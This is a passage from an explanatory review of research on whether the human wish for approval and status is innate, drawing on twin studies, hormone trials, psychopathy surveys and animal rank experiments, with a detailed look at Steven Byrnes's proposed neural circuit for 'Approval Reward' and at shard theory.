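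Genes could instead make a few signs of approval rewarding, such as eye contact, a smile and a warm tone of voice. A baby could enjoy these without knowing what the other person was thinking. She would then learn to find whatever predicted these signs rewarding too. At first she would try to get smiles from the people in front of her, and then she would notice that this works only while they are watching. She would care about the opinions of absent people, and about false impressions, only once she understood that people have beliefs and keep them when they leave. Byrnes's proposed circuit for Approval Reward works roughly this way. If this account is right, late-signing deaf children should want to please people at the usual age, but start worrying later than usual about opinions they can't observe.

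Toddlers' behavior fits the second order better. They seem to care about a watching adult's reaction before they can reliably show that they know what adults have in mind. At 24 months, children already use a remote control differently depending on whether an adult who disapproved is watching, about two years before most pass the Maxi task. In the ManyBabies experiment, children of about the same age didn't distinguish a person who knew something from one who didn't.

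One could keep the belief-based design by arguing, as Onishi and Baillargeon do, that toddlers understand beliefs long before they can talk about them. One could also build the drive on a simpler mental state. Wellman and colleagues describe wanting something as easier to understand than believing something, and they don't claim that three-year-olds know nothing about minds. A toddler might grasp "she likes what I did" without grasping "she wrongly thinks I did it", and the toddler experiments can't rule out a drive that begins with the first thought.

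Even a response to being watched may involve some theory of mind. *The Role of Eye Gaze During Natural Social Interactions*, a review, holds that a person who reacts to an observer has to consider at least what the observer can see. This requires much less than understanding a false belief, and the homesigners did it easily. A newborn's attraction to eyes or smiles need not involve considering what anyone else can see.

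The order of development can help us choose between these two innate designs, but it can't show that smiles are rewarding from birth, because a learned liking for smiles would produce the same order. An eight-year-old late signer who failed the Maxi task but hid her mistakes from a watching teacher would be good evidence that wanting approval doesn't depend on understanding false beliefs.

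## What do twins, hormones, psychopathy and other animals show?

By the time children can take part in most experiments, they have been learning from other people's smiles and frowns for months or years. Some researchers therefore look for inherited influences more directly by comparing twins, giving people hormones, scanning brains, and studying other species or people who seem to lack ordinary social feelings. Most of this work concerns dominance or holding power, and only a little concerns the wish to be admired.

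### Twins who like to lead

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about as many as other siblings do. If identical twins resemble each other more in some trait, genes may be the reason. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, give the usual formula:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

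Heritability is the share of the differences between people that this method attributes to genes. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, heritability is 0.40, or 40 percent.

The personality scale closest to a wish for status is probably "social potency", which measures how persuasive people think they are and how much they enjoy taking charge and being noticed. In 1988, Auke Tellegen and colleagues reported scores from 331 pairs of twins who grew up together and 71 pairs who grew up apart. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.65 if they grew up together and 0.56 if they grew up apart, so sharing a home made little difference. The researchers estimated heritability at 0.54.

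The fraternal twins who grew up together correlated at only 0.08. From that, the simple formula gives a heritability of 1.14, which is impossible because genes can't explain more than 100% of the differences. The trait may depend on particular combinations of genes, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins seldom do. Or fraternal twins in the same home may sort themselves into a leader and a follower, which would make them less alike than their genes alone would.

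Estimates for leadership vary more. *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior*, a review, puts the genetic share at 30 to 60 percent depending on how researchers define leadership, and at about 30 percent for who holds a leadership role. Work experience explained another 17 percent of the differences in who held one. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* examined people's DNA instead of comparing twins, and attributes only 3 to 9 percent of the differences in holding a leadership position to common genetic variants. Part of the gap may come from rare variants, which this method leaves out.

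Twins may also influence each other, which would make the twin estimates too high. Card and his coauthors found this in earnings data on 44,500 pairs of American twins. Some firms pay more than others for similar workers, and the heritability of working for a high-paying firm appeared to be 0.21. But about 11 percent of same-sex twins worked at the same firm, twice the share of other same-sex siblings. When the researchers excluded pairs who worked together, the estimate fell to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Identical twins could similarly end up with the same social standing because they share friends or bring each other into the same clubs and jobs.

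Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is due to genes, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether the wish for status is innate. Genes give nearly everyone two hands, yet the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero, because most people with fewer have lost one in an accident. If everyone had an equally strong innate drive for status, its heritability would be zero.

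Conversely, the desire for status could be heritable even if no gene specifies a reward for it. Suppose nobody is born caring about status, but tall, quick-witted or good-looking children get more out of impressing people. Those children would learn to value status more than others do, and identical twins would resemble each other in how much they wanted it.

Byrnes relies on heritability more than this allows. In comments on *Social drives 2*, his 2025 post on Approval Reward, he says he usually explains personality differences within a culture by differences in the strength of people's innate drives, mostly because of twin research. He accepts that genes may work through experience, as when an easily hurt child remembers a humiliation that another child would have forgotten. But if they do, the twin results also fit a learned wish for status. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller's argument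 from heritability against shard theory, the view that people learn most of their values from simple rewards, has the same problem.

### Testosterone and competition

The largest test of the popular link between testosterone and a drive to win found no clear effect. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 Canadian men a nasal gel containing either testosterone or a placebo. Half an hour later, the men chose whether to earn money at a fixed rate for each piece of work or in a tournament. The share who chose the tournament was 1.9 percentage points higher in the testosterone group, a difference that could easily be chance. The plausible range ran from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8.

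The men also decided how much to give to charity at different costs to them per dollar of benefit. The researchers reasoned that if testosterone makes men seek status, it should make them care less about the cost, because an expensive gift earns more respect. They found no such effect. Earlier trials had reported that testosterone affected several kinds of economic decision, but none of those with significant results had more than 118 participants.

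This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on men's taste for competition. It is weaker evidence about status, because the men sat at separate computer stations, learned their earnings only after the experiment, and had no audience to admire a winner or a generous giver. A man who badly wanted to outrank others might have seen little point in competing in this setting.

Longer testosterone treatment may have a larger effect. *Testosterone Treatment, Weight Loss, and Health-related Quality of Life and Psychosocial Function* describes a two-year trial in Australian men aged 50 or over who were at high risk of diabetes. Men who received testosterone came to rate their own social status higher than men who received a placebo did, although the groups did not differ on most other measures of well-being. Only 648 of the 1,007 men had complete data. The men also rated how much status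 they thought they had, not how much they wanted, and feeling fitter could have raised those ratings.

Some researchers think testosterone promotes dominance only when the stress hormone cortisol is low. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cites a meta-analysis of 33 studies that found a small effect of this kind. The effect was stronger for direct measures of status than for aggression, but its size varied widely between studies, and even its direction was inconsistent. Dreber and her coauthors found no support for the hypothesis in their own data.

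Even a reliable effect of testosterone would not show whether the motive is innate or learned. The hormone might strengthen an innate drive, or it might make people bolder in pursuing whatever they had learned to want. Its effects can depend on an animal's age. In *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents*, testosterone raised male hamsters' aggression scores overall, but treated hamsters that had not reached puberty still adopted more defensive postures than treated adults.

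### What a response in the reward system means

In 2008, two brain-imaging studies linked reputation and rank to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn from reward. Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato had volunteers pick cards to win money, and separately showed them words that strangers had supposedly chosen to describe them. Flattering descriptions and winning money activated some of the same parts of the striatum.

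Caroline Zink and colleagues had volunteers play a simple game for money alongside two other players, one ranked above them and one below. The other players did not actually exist. The lower part of the striatum responded more when volunteers saw the higher-ranked player than when they saw the lower-ranked one.

Like the brain scans that Heyes reviews, these can't show whether genes or learning made reputation and rank rewarding. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from monkeys' dopamine cells, which send signals to the striatum, and showed how learning changes the reward system's response. The cells first fired when a monkey got juice. After training, they fired at a light that predicted the juice, and no longer at the juice itself. Praise should therefore activate the reward system whether it has been rewarding from birth or, like the light, has come to predict good things, in its case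 since infancy.

Zink's result also counts against reading the striatum's response as pleasure in having rank, because the volunteers were looking at somebody who outranked them. The response more likely reflects how much attention such a person deserves. A higher-ranked player might be worth watching, beating or being careful of, and people could learn all of this.

### Psychopathy and the use of pity

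Byrnes makes a more original argument, based on people who seem to lack social feelings. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that involves callousness, manipulation and recklessness. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he suggests that some high-functioning "sociopaths" (his word) show what social life looks like when someone relies on learned strategy alone. They are known for making others feel sorry for them, which is a good way to get favors. Most people use this tactic much less. Byrnes thinks they avoid it because they want admiration for its own sake, and being pitied is incompatible with being admired. Someone who doesn't want admiration for its own sake would not have this reason to avoid pity.

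In *Social drives 2*, he later proposed that this kind of sociopathy stems from low physiological arousal, meaning that the heart, sweat glands and so on react weakly to events. He thinks that arousal in response to another person multiplies the strength of Approval Reward, but not of hunger or most other drives. So these people should want food and money as much as anyone, but should want approval mainly for what it gets them. They could still enjoy power over others, because he attributes the pursuit of dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared".

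Impulsiveness, which is often part of psychopathy, could also explain the habit of seeking pity, without any innate drive. Seeking pity can win a favor today, but a person who gets a reputation for helplessness loses respect over months or years. A psychopathic person might ignore that later loss even if everybody's wish for admiration were learned. Someone who seeks pity in one place may also want admiration in another, as when a man pleads poverty to his landlord and boasts to his colleagues. *Social drives 2* quotes the psychologist Martha Stout to link the tactic to sociopathy, but Byrnes gives no figures for how often sociopaths use it.

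Questionnaires test his prediction more directly, and their results go against it. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) surveyed 281 and then 310 American adults. People with more psychopathic traits agreed more strongly with statements such as "Having the respect of others is essential to me". The association remained after the researchers controlled for how much people wanted to be liked and accepted, with partial correlations of about 0.24 and 0.28 in the two surveys. The correlation for meanness, the part of psychopathy closest to a lack of empathy, was weaker but still positive, at about 0.15. The questions concerned respect and admiration, not fear or control, so a separate drive for dominance doesn't explain the answers.

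Byrnes could reply that these people want respect as a means, because a manipulator needs others to trust him. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, make this reply less convincing, because they asked people what they *enjoy*. Their online survey of 505 adults produced these correlations:

| Psychopathic trait | Enjoying admiration | Enjoying cruelty | Enjoying kindness |
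|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of empathy and similar traits | 0.01 | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Manipulativeness | 0.10 | 0.65 | −0.39 |
| Impulsive lifestyle | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.27 |
| Antisocial behavior | −0.06 | 0.60 | −0.45 |

People low in empathy enjoyed admiration about as much as others did. Manipulative people enjoyed it slightly more, though this difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for age. If lack of empathy and indifference to approval came from the same weak circuit, people low in empathy should have enjoyed admiration much less than others did.

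In a second study, Foulkes and her coauthors measured how fast 110 people responded when they could earn a pound sign or a Facebook "Like". More manipulative people responded faster for the Like relative to the pound sign. The researchers suggest that people who use others particularly value approval. But both symbols get their meaning from experience, so this result can't show whether the pleasure of approval is innate.

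These studies are weak tests of Byrnes's idea because they surveyed ordinary adults, few of whom would qualify as psychopaths, and didn't measure arousal. Byrnes thinks that clinical diagnoses combine people who have low arousal with people who mainly have trouble with anger, and he makes his claim only about the low-arousal group. The surveys might have included hardly anyone from that group. The results therefore don't refute his hypothesis, but there is almost no evidence for it beyond the observations that suggested it.

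The link between psychopathy and dominance is better established. *Subclinical Primary Psychopathy, but Not Physical Formidability or Attractiveness, Predicts Conversational Dominance* found that people with more of the callous, manipulative traits of psychopathy tended to dominate conversations with strangers. But according to the paper, strangers may let someone talk either because they are giving way in a contest or because they respect the speaker.

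### Rank in monkeys and mice

Other animals don't have human culture, so an interest in rank that they share with humans can't come from it. In 2005, Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt let thirsty male rhesus macaques choose between juice alone and juice with a picture of another monkey. The researchers varied the amounts of juice to measure how much the macaques valued each picture. The macaques gave up some juice to see the faces of high-ranking monkeys, but looked at low-ranking ones only when they got extra juice for it.

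The macaques gave up juice to look at high-ranking males, not to gain rank themselves. A subordinate has good reason to watch a male who might attack him, so the choice could reflect fear or caution as well as admiration. A monkey has to learn which of its neighbors ranks high, yet its brain can make the sight of that neighbor worth more than juice. The experiment can't show whether an innate mechanism assigned this value or whether the monkeys learned that watching powerful males is useful.

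Mouse experiments test the causes of rank itself more directly. In a common test, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one forces the other back out. In 2011, Fei Wang, Hailan Hu and colleagues altered the strength of connections between cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Strengthening the connections raised a mouse's rank in its cage, and weakening them lowered it.

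In 2017, Tingting Zhou, Hu and colleagues used light to activate cells in this region during the contest. Mice that usually lost began pushing and resisting more, and beat cage-mates that had outranked them. After six or more such wins, they generally kept their new rank the next day without the light. Winning had strengthened the connections to this region from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. The winners also did better when competing for a warm spot in a cold cage.

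So mice inherit brain circuitry that affects who wins, but winning changes that circuitry. The experiments don't show that mice want rank. Like the toddlers who want the same truck, a persistent mouse could rise in rank while wanting only to reach the other end of the tube.

In 2016, Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues found that some male mice learned to poke their noses into a port to reach a weaker male and attack him, so the chance to attack was itself a reward for them. This is the clearest sign in animals of an inherited motive that could lead to dominance, though enjoying an attack isn't the same as enjoying the deference that follows.

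These animal findings are hard to apply to prestige. The tube test measures which mouse gives way under pressure, and nobody has shown that mice care whether their cage-mates think well of them. The macaques' interest in high-ranking faces might be an early form of the attention people give to someone they admire. But like Henrich and Gil-White's theory, that would mainly help explain why people grant prestige.

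### Separate origins for dominance and prestige

The animal evidence makes it plausible that part of the human pursuit of dominance depends on mechanisms much older than our species. A readiness to fight, pleasure in beating a rival and a tendency to persist after winning would be enough to start that pursuit, and none of these requires theory of mind. The pursuit of prestige, by contrast, requires a person to care about other people's good opinion.

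Personality research gives some support for treating dominance and prestige as separate motives. In *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence*, teenagers who wanted to lead by dominance scored higher on dominant and egocentric traits (a correlation of 0.38). Those who wanted to lead by prestige reported more concern for others (0.27), but this link nearly vanished when their mothers did the rating. The pleasures of dominance and prestige also seem to be separate. In the survey by Foulkes and colleagues, callous people enjoyed embarrassing others far more than most people do, but did not differ in how much they enjoyed admiration.

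However, motives can differ in this way without either being innate. A strong, aggressive child gets more by frightening people, and a kind or clever child gets more by impressing them, so each could learn to value the kind of status that has worked for them. Mahadevan and Jordan's results also make the division less clear, since the people who cared least about others still wanted to be respected by them.

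A better test would measure arousal directly and see how much people give up for different social rewards. Researchers could repeat the card game in which players gave up part of their chance of winning money for a round of applause, and add a version in which the winner gets to order the others around. If Byrnes is right, players whose bodies react weakly to other people should give up little for applause, even when they give up as much as other players for the power to give orders.

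## How could genes specify a motive about what other people think?

Suppose the young violinist realizes that her teacher admires her, and the thought pleases her. If an innate drive produces the pleasure, circuitry that her genes specify must somehow respond to that thought. But the thought depends on things she has learned since birth, such as who her teacher is and what good playing sounds like, and her genes can't contain a description of either.

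Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, asks how fixed circuitry can respond to the meaning of concepts that the brain has learned but not labeled. He calls this a symbol grounding problem. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex and starts life with random connections. The "Steering Subsystem" is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits in detail. Primary rewards come from the Steering Subsystem, but the thought "she admires me" is a pattern of activity in the cortex.

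### A thought with no fixed address

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The cells in his cortex that represent this insult depend on what he has learned about Rita, politics and how people hint at things, so different cells would represent it in someone else. Genes can't connect those cells to a circuit that makes insults hurt, because which cells will represent the insult isn't determined in advance.

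Most people's cortexes share a broad layout, with some areas for sound and others for vision, but it is too coarse to help genes specify a motive about what other people think. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) compares hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute with hearing from Jun that Fang does. The two thoughts use the same kinds of information, yet one might thrill you and the other might not.

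Learning also doesn't fully explain the connection, because a learning rule needs a signal that indicates when it was right. When a child learns which foods are sweet, her tongue supplies that signal. To learn which of her thoughts are about being admired, she would need a signal that she is being admired, and no sense organ provides one.

Byrnes acknowledges that a skeptic could treat this problem as a reason to reject his picture of the brain, in which the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. But even if children inherit a concept of belief, genes would still need a way to attach a reward to particular beliefs.

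### Turner's argument that learned concepts are out of reach

AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes mostly can't specify a motive about what other people think. He starts with engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The system will learn a concept of a tree, but before training, the engineers can't write a program that finds the concept among the system's connections, because they don't know where it will be or what form it will take. Turner argues that the same problem applies to genes and the brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner. His list of things that genes can't detect includes whether you think somebody has higher status than you.

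Turner accepts that genes can build circuits that respond to sensory input, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. For example, genes could specify a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward.

Turner also considers whether learned concepts form in predictable places in the brain. If nearly everyone's concept of a person formed in the same spot, genes could connect a circuit to that spot. But people who are blind from birth develop a very different arrangement of brain areas, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place. Since blind people care about others too, he infers that no such circuit explains why people care about one another. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but genes might connect a circuit to a concept in some other way.

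Turner estimated a 4 percent chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. He raised it to 8 percent after talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, and then lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, and Daniel Lehrman replied that it could be traced to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The dispute shows that calling a behavior innate can hide how it develops, but it has little bearing on whether genes can make a learned concept rewarding.

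A later review posted under Turner's essay makes a stronger objection. The reviewer points out that animals had circuits for things like fear and hunger before they had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict the signals it receives from the body, which reflect what those older circuits are doing. So when a person thinks about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, the thought is already connected to the older circuits for fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

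### Shard theory and Miller's reply

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, made the argument part of shard theory. In this theory, genes supply fairly simple rewards and ways of learning, and each reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. A "shard" is a learned influence on behavior that becomes active in situations like those where it formed. The violinist's wish for admiration would then be a shard built up by years of smiles, hugs and treats.

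Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022) on the grounds that people's values are partly heritable. As with the twin studies of leadership, this doesn't show that any gene refers to a value, since genes can also act through something simpler, such as how much a child enjoys hugs. Miller's evidence counts against the view that genes give everybody the same rewards and abilities, but shard theory doesn't require that view.

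A commenter on Miller's essay guesses that describing the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes but around 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Genes therefore can't specify everything people will come to want, but a few thousand lines could include a drive for approval if that drive can be described briefly.

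### How a gosling learns what to follow

Imprinting in birds shows how genes can make an animal care about something even though they can't encode a description of it. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but if she is missing, the gosling may follow another animal, a boot or a box.

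Byrnes suggests a mechanism, though he says he doesn't know the research on imprinting well. A simple circuit in the gosling's brainstem reacts to anything that looks roughly like a mother. Whenever it reacts, it sends a training signal to another group of cells, which can learn to recognize what the gosling is looking at in much more detail. The training signal stops after the critical period, so these cells keep responding to the particular goose they learned to recognize. Their output runs along a connection that genes specify, so genes can also specify a reward for that output.

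Genes thus only have to specify a crude cue, a set of cells that learn what goes with it, and where those cells send their output, not where the gosling's brain will store its concept of its mother. Goslings' imprinting on boots and boxes shows how crude the cue is.

This solution works because a gosling can see its mother while it learns. A child can't see what her teacher thinks of her, so Byrnes's proposal for people needs another way to produce the training signal.

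### From a face to another person's feelings

The proposal starts with innate detectors of other people. Byrnes thinks the brainstem reacts to simple signs of a human being, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or a touch. These detectors make mistakes, just as a crude spider detector might react to a centipede and miss a spider sitting still. When a person detector reacts, it triggers what he calls the "social attention reflex".

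The next component extends such reactions from things a person senses to things she thinks about. A "short-term predictor" is a group of cells that learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before an innate reaction. After a few spiders have frightened her, it responds to the word "spider" or to news that one is behind her. Its output can then trigger the reaction by itself. In the same way, thinking about an absent friend can set off the social attention reflex.

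In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why this prediction has to happen before the brain computes reward. If a spider were unpleasant only while you could see it, you would soon learn to deal with spiders by closing your eyes. That doesn't help if believing that a spider is nearby also produces a negative reward. For the same reason, someone can enjoy a compliment an hour late, when she works out that a confusing remark was meant kindly.

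Byrnes then needs a predictor that recognizes feelings. He proposes one that learns to recognize pleasure by comparing patterns in a person's cortex with the pleasure she feels. It learns only while she is paying attention to how her own body feels. At other times, it still produces an output but doesn't change. This restriction matters because people often think about feelings they don't have. Someone reading about a furious character may feel only slightly angry, so a predictor that went on learning while she read would get worse at recognizing anger.

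Now suppose the violinist's teacher turns toward her and smiles. Seeing the teacher's face triggers the social attention reflex, which draws the girl's attention to the teacher and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Her concept of pleasure no longer has to match how she feels, so it can respond to what she is looking at. She associates smiles with pleasure, so the smile activates the concept. The predictor then responds much as it would if she were pleased herself. Because the reflex is active, a gate opens and lets the Steering Subsystem treat this output as a sign of someone else's pleasure.

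In this design, the girl has to learn what the smile means, since it is not a primary reward. Byrnes suggests that people learn this partly by noticing that they smile when they are pleased. That is harder for a baby, who can't see her own face. She might learn it instead from parents who smile while they play with her, because she is often happy then too.

The brain would also need to distinguish the girl's reaction to her teacher from the teacher's own feelings. In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a bullying boss. One predictor learns that meetings with her are stressful for you, and makes you tense when she approaches. A separate predictor, which has learned only from your own bodily feelings, responds when Zoe herself looks stressed.

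Byrnes infers that social instincts can respond directly only to what another person seems to feel. If you picture Zoe looking at a saxophone, your Steering Subsystem has no signal for the saxophone, but it already has signals for pleasure, pain and excitement. So when you think "she admires me", it receives only something like "this person is pleased".

The proposal avoids Turner's argument because genes have to specify some detectors, predictors and a gate, rather than locate the concept of admiration. Turner thinks genes can specify simple machinery of this sort.

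### What turns another person's pleasure into reward

A signal that someone else is pleased doesn't by itself make you want to please them, so Byrnes adds a setting in the Steering Subsystem that ranges from friend to enemy. When you see someone as a friend, their pleasure rewards you and their displeasure punishes you. When you see them as an enemy, these effects reverse, which produces spite. Byrnes doesn't fully explain what determines the setting, but he suggests that you tend to see people as friends if they have brought you good things.

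Arousal then scales the reward. For example, Byrnes likes both his boss and his neighbor, but more is at stake with his boss, so he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings. Byrnes also uses arousal to explain sociopathy.

The following example uses invented numbers and is only an illustration, since Byrnes gives no formula. Suppose that:

reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × perceived pleasure

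| Person who turns to look at you | Arousal | Friend-or-enemy setting | Perceived pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, pleased | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| Boss, displeased | 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| Neighbor, pleased | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Enemy, pleased | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.20 |
| Enemy, displeased | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.20 |

In this example, you like the boss and the neighbor equally, and they are equally pleased with you, but the boss's pleasure counts four times as much. The real relationship is probably more complicated. For example, Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when an encounter is overwhelming.

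### Why the reward mostly concerns oneself

As described so far, the circuit would make people want their friends to be happy, whatever the cause of that happiness. To explain why you want to be admired, it has to respond to how others feel about *you*. Byrnes argues that it does this without any extra mechanism, because of when it is most active.

The innate detectors react strongly when someone turns to face you, makes eye contact or says "hey" to get your attention. At such moments, that person is nearly always thinking about you. If the teacher looks pleased just as she turns to the violinist, the girl's playing is probably the reason. Over many such moments, the girl learns to want her teacher to be pleased with her. The circuit works because people tend to look at what they are thinking about, so it doesn't need to detect the teacher's thoughts directly. Similarly, the gosling's circuit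 works because the first large moving thing a gosling sees is usually its mother.

The same circuit could therefore produce both compassion and a wish for admiration, although some people seem to have much more of one than the other. Byrnes's explanation is that different things set the circuit off in different people. He imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit would be active mostly when others were thinking about her, so she would care more about being admired than about how others were doing. He suggests that many autistic people show the reverse pattern, because they notice people easily but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it.

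Phoebe's case could help Byrnes explain the survey in which callous people enjoyed kindness less than others did but enjoyed admiration about as much, because a circuit that needed a strong stimulus could produce that result. But the theory can accommodate nearly any mixture of compassion and desire for admiration, which makes it harder to refute. It would be a better explanation if researchers measured how people react to eye contact and then predicted the mixture from that. Byrnes guessed in 2024 that people with weak arousal would tend to want status more than they feel compassion, but said he hadn't checked.

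### The drive to feel feared

Byrnes's circuit for approval responds to other people's pleasure, so it can't explain why someone would enjoy frightening them. He proposes a separate "drive to feel feared" to explain this. It would work in much the same way, except that the predictor would detect fear or submission instead of pleasure. Arousal would again scale the reward, and eye contact would again make it likely that the other person's fear was about you.

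Byrnes proposes that this drive evolved because an animal that others submit to gets food and mates without having to fight. He also notes a flaw in the proposed circuit. If a bully threatens you and your friend, and your friend gives in, the circuit might reward you for your friend's fear. He suggests that the circuit could switch off whenever you are afraid yourself. This fix is plausible, but the only reason to think the brain has it is that the circuit would be flawed without it.

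### How the theory changed

Byrnes has revised his account several times. *Social status part 2/2* proposes a dedicated drive to feel liked or admired but does not explain how the brain might implement it. In *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?*, he explored the idea that the brainstem could distinguish another person's feelings from one's own by where attention is directed in space. He later called that post wrong.

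The 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* replaced the dedicated drive with the circuit for compassion and spite. Its author previously thought people want admiration from those they admire, but he now thinks they want it from anyone who seems important to them, as long as they don't see that person as an enemy. He mentions his nine-year-old, who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

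One of Byrnes's examples fits this change poorly. He says he would be more pleased to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that some obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. If importance means influence over his life, the official should matter more. So arousal must also depend on something else, and Byrnes accepts that it has many causes, including an innate reaction to tall people.

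In 2025, *Social drives 1* divided the circuit's rewards into four groups. A friend's feelings produce Sympathy Reward when the friend isn't thinking about you and Approval Reward when they are. The corresponding rewards for enemies are Schadenfreude Reward, which makes their suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward, which makes it pleasant to pick fights with them. Approval Reward now refers to some of the rewards this circuit produces, rather than to a separate circuit.

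Byrnes updated the original 2024 post in May 2026 and published a revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), on May 27. The updated post replaced the original's brainstem signal for "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species) with the social attention reflex. It also gave a more explicit description of the predictor that learns from one's own feelings, calling it an "interoceptive concept finder". The main idea, that people read others' feelings through predictors trained on their own, stayed the same.

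### Objections and rival mechanisms

One of several objections from readers of the post was that the predictors would learn too much. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a dark basement, you don't become afraid of exercise bikes, although you saw the two together. Byrnes first answered that attention would mostly be on the spider, then conceded that this was inadequate. He now accepts that the brain learns a very weak link between bikes and danger, which would become noticeable only if spiders jumped out of several bikes. That seems reasonable for spiders, but for approval it means that the circuit has to pick out a pattern from many moments when a person looks pleased for unrelated reasons.

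Another reader doubted that thinking "she's happy" is similar enough to being happy for the same predictor to respond to both. The reader argued that if it were, people could reward themselves by pretending that everyone was happy. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts only have to overlap, as "I am juggling" overlaps with "you are juggling", and that people can't choose to believe something they know is false. He said that part of his reasoning depends on details of brain algorithms he doesn't want to discuss publicly, so outsiders can't fully assess his answer.

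The idea that people understand others through their own emotions is not new. An editor's note to Mason's *With a Little Help from Our Friends* (2014) describes it as an assumption behind models in social neuroscience. Byrnes's more unusual claims are that the brain stops the predictor from learning at certain moments, and that a reflex marks the feeling as someone else's.

A simpler mechanism would be the innate reward for smiles and other signs of approval described earlier. A reader suggested something similar, that the brain analyzes facial expressions directly. Byrnes thinks this is probably not the main explanation because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. His objection works against a drive that depends only on seeing faces, but less well against one that also responds to a warm voice or a gentle touch, which a blind baby can hear and feel. His own theory relies on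 innate responses to voices and touch, so he can't object that genes can't specify them.

The simpler mechanism less easily explains why people enjoy approval that they only hear about or imagine, although predictors could extend a reaction to a warm voice just as they extend a fear of spiders. The two theories might be hard to distinguish in adults. Their predictions would differ most when someone shows pleasure in an unfamiliar way, such as a teacher whose only sign of pleasure is tapping her pencil. Once a child knew what the tapping meant, Byrnes's circuit should make it rewarding immediately, while a drive built on smiles and warm voices should make it rewarding only after it had led to them.

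Byrnes thinks that people follow norms largely because they want others to approve. Other researchers propose a separate evolved system for norms, which Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes as a set of mechanisms for learning the local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. If such a system exists, there is less for Approval Reward to explain, but a person could have both. Byrnes himself writes that a single circuit for so many social motives is elegant but not something one should expect in advance, since there could as easily have been two, three or seven circuits.

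### What is known and what is guesswork

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his argument. He considers the division between learning and steering, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and learning rate and about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He is least confident about the specific social drives, the part of the theory that matters most for status. He calls his account of these drives, including the circuit that produces Approval Reward, much more speculative and at best oversimplified.

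The parts he trusts most have the most support from neuroscience. One group of cells in the hypothalamus seems to coordinate the response to hunger, making food more rewarding and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Other groups control innate social behavior in rodents. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that a small group of hypothalamic neurons signals social interaction or isolation. The hypothalamus can therefore respond to an animal's social situation, but this finding doesn't show that it receives information about another individual's feelings.

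Rats sometimes act for another rat's benefit. In one experiment that Byrnes cites, rats freed trapped rats, but only ones they were friendly toward. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain this. For example, a happy rat might squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding.

Nobody has identified the cells that would make up Byrnes's proposed social circuit. He guesses that those for the social attention reflex are in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, and that the friend-or-enemy setting depends on two groups of cells that inhibit each other, probably also in the hypothalamus. He is less sure where the predictor that reads feelings would be, and lists several possible regions. He also doesn't know how the brain would briefly turn attention away from the body. Arousal is better understood. Byrnes thinks its main controller is the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000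 cells whose activity can rise and fall within half a second.

To test the theory, Byrnes proposes starting with an innate detector, such as the one for faces. Researchers would trace where its cells send their signals, then search each destination for the cells that control the social attention reflex. A complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain would make the search easier, and he thinks one is possible within years.

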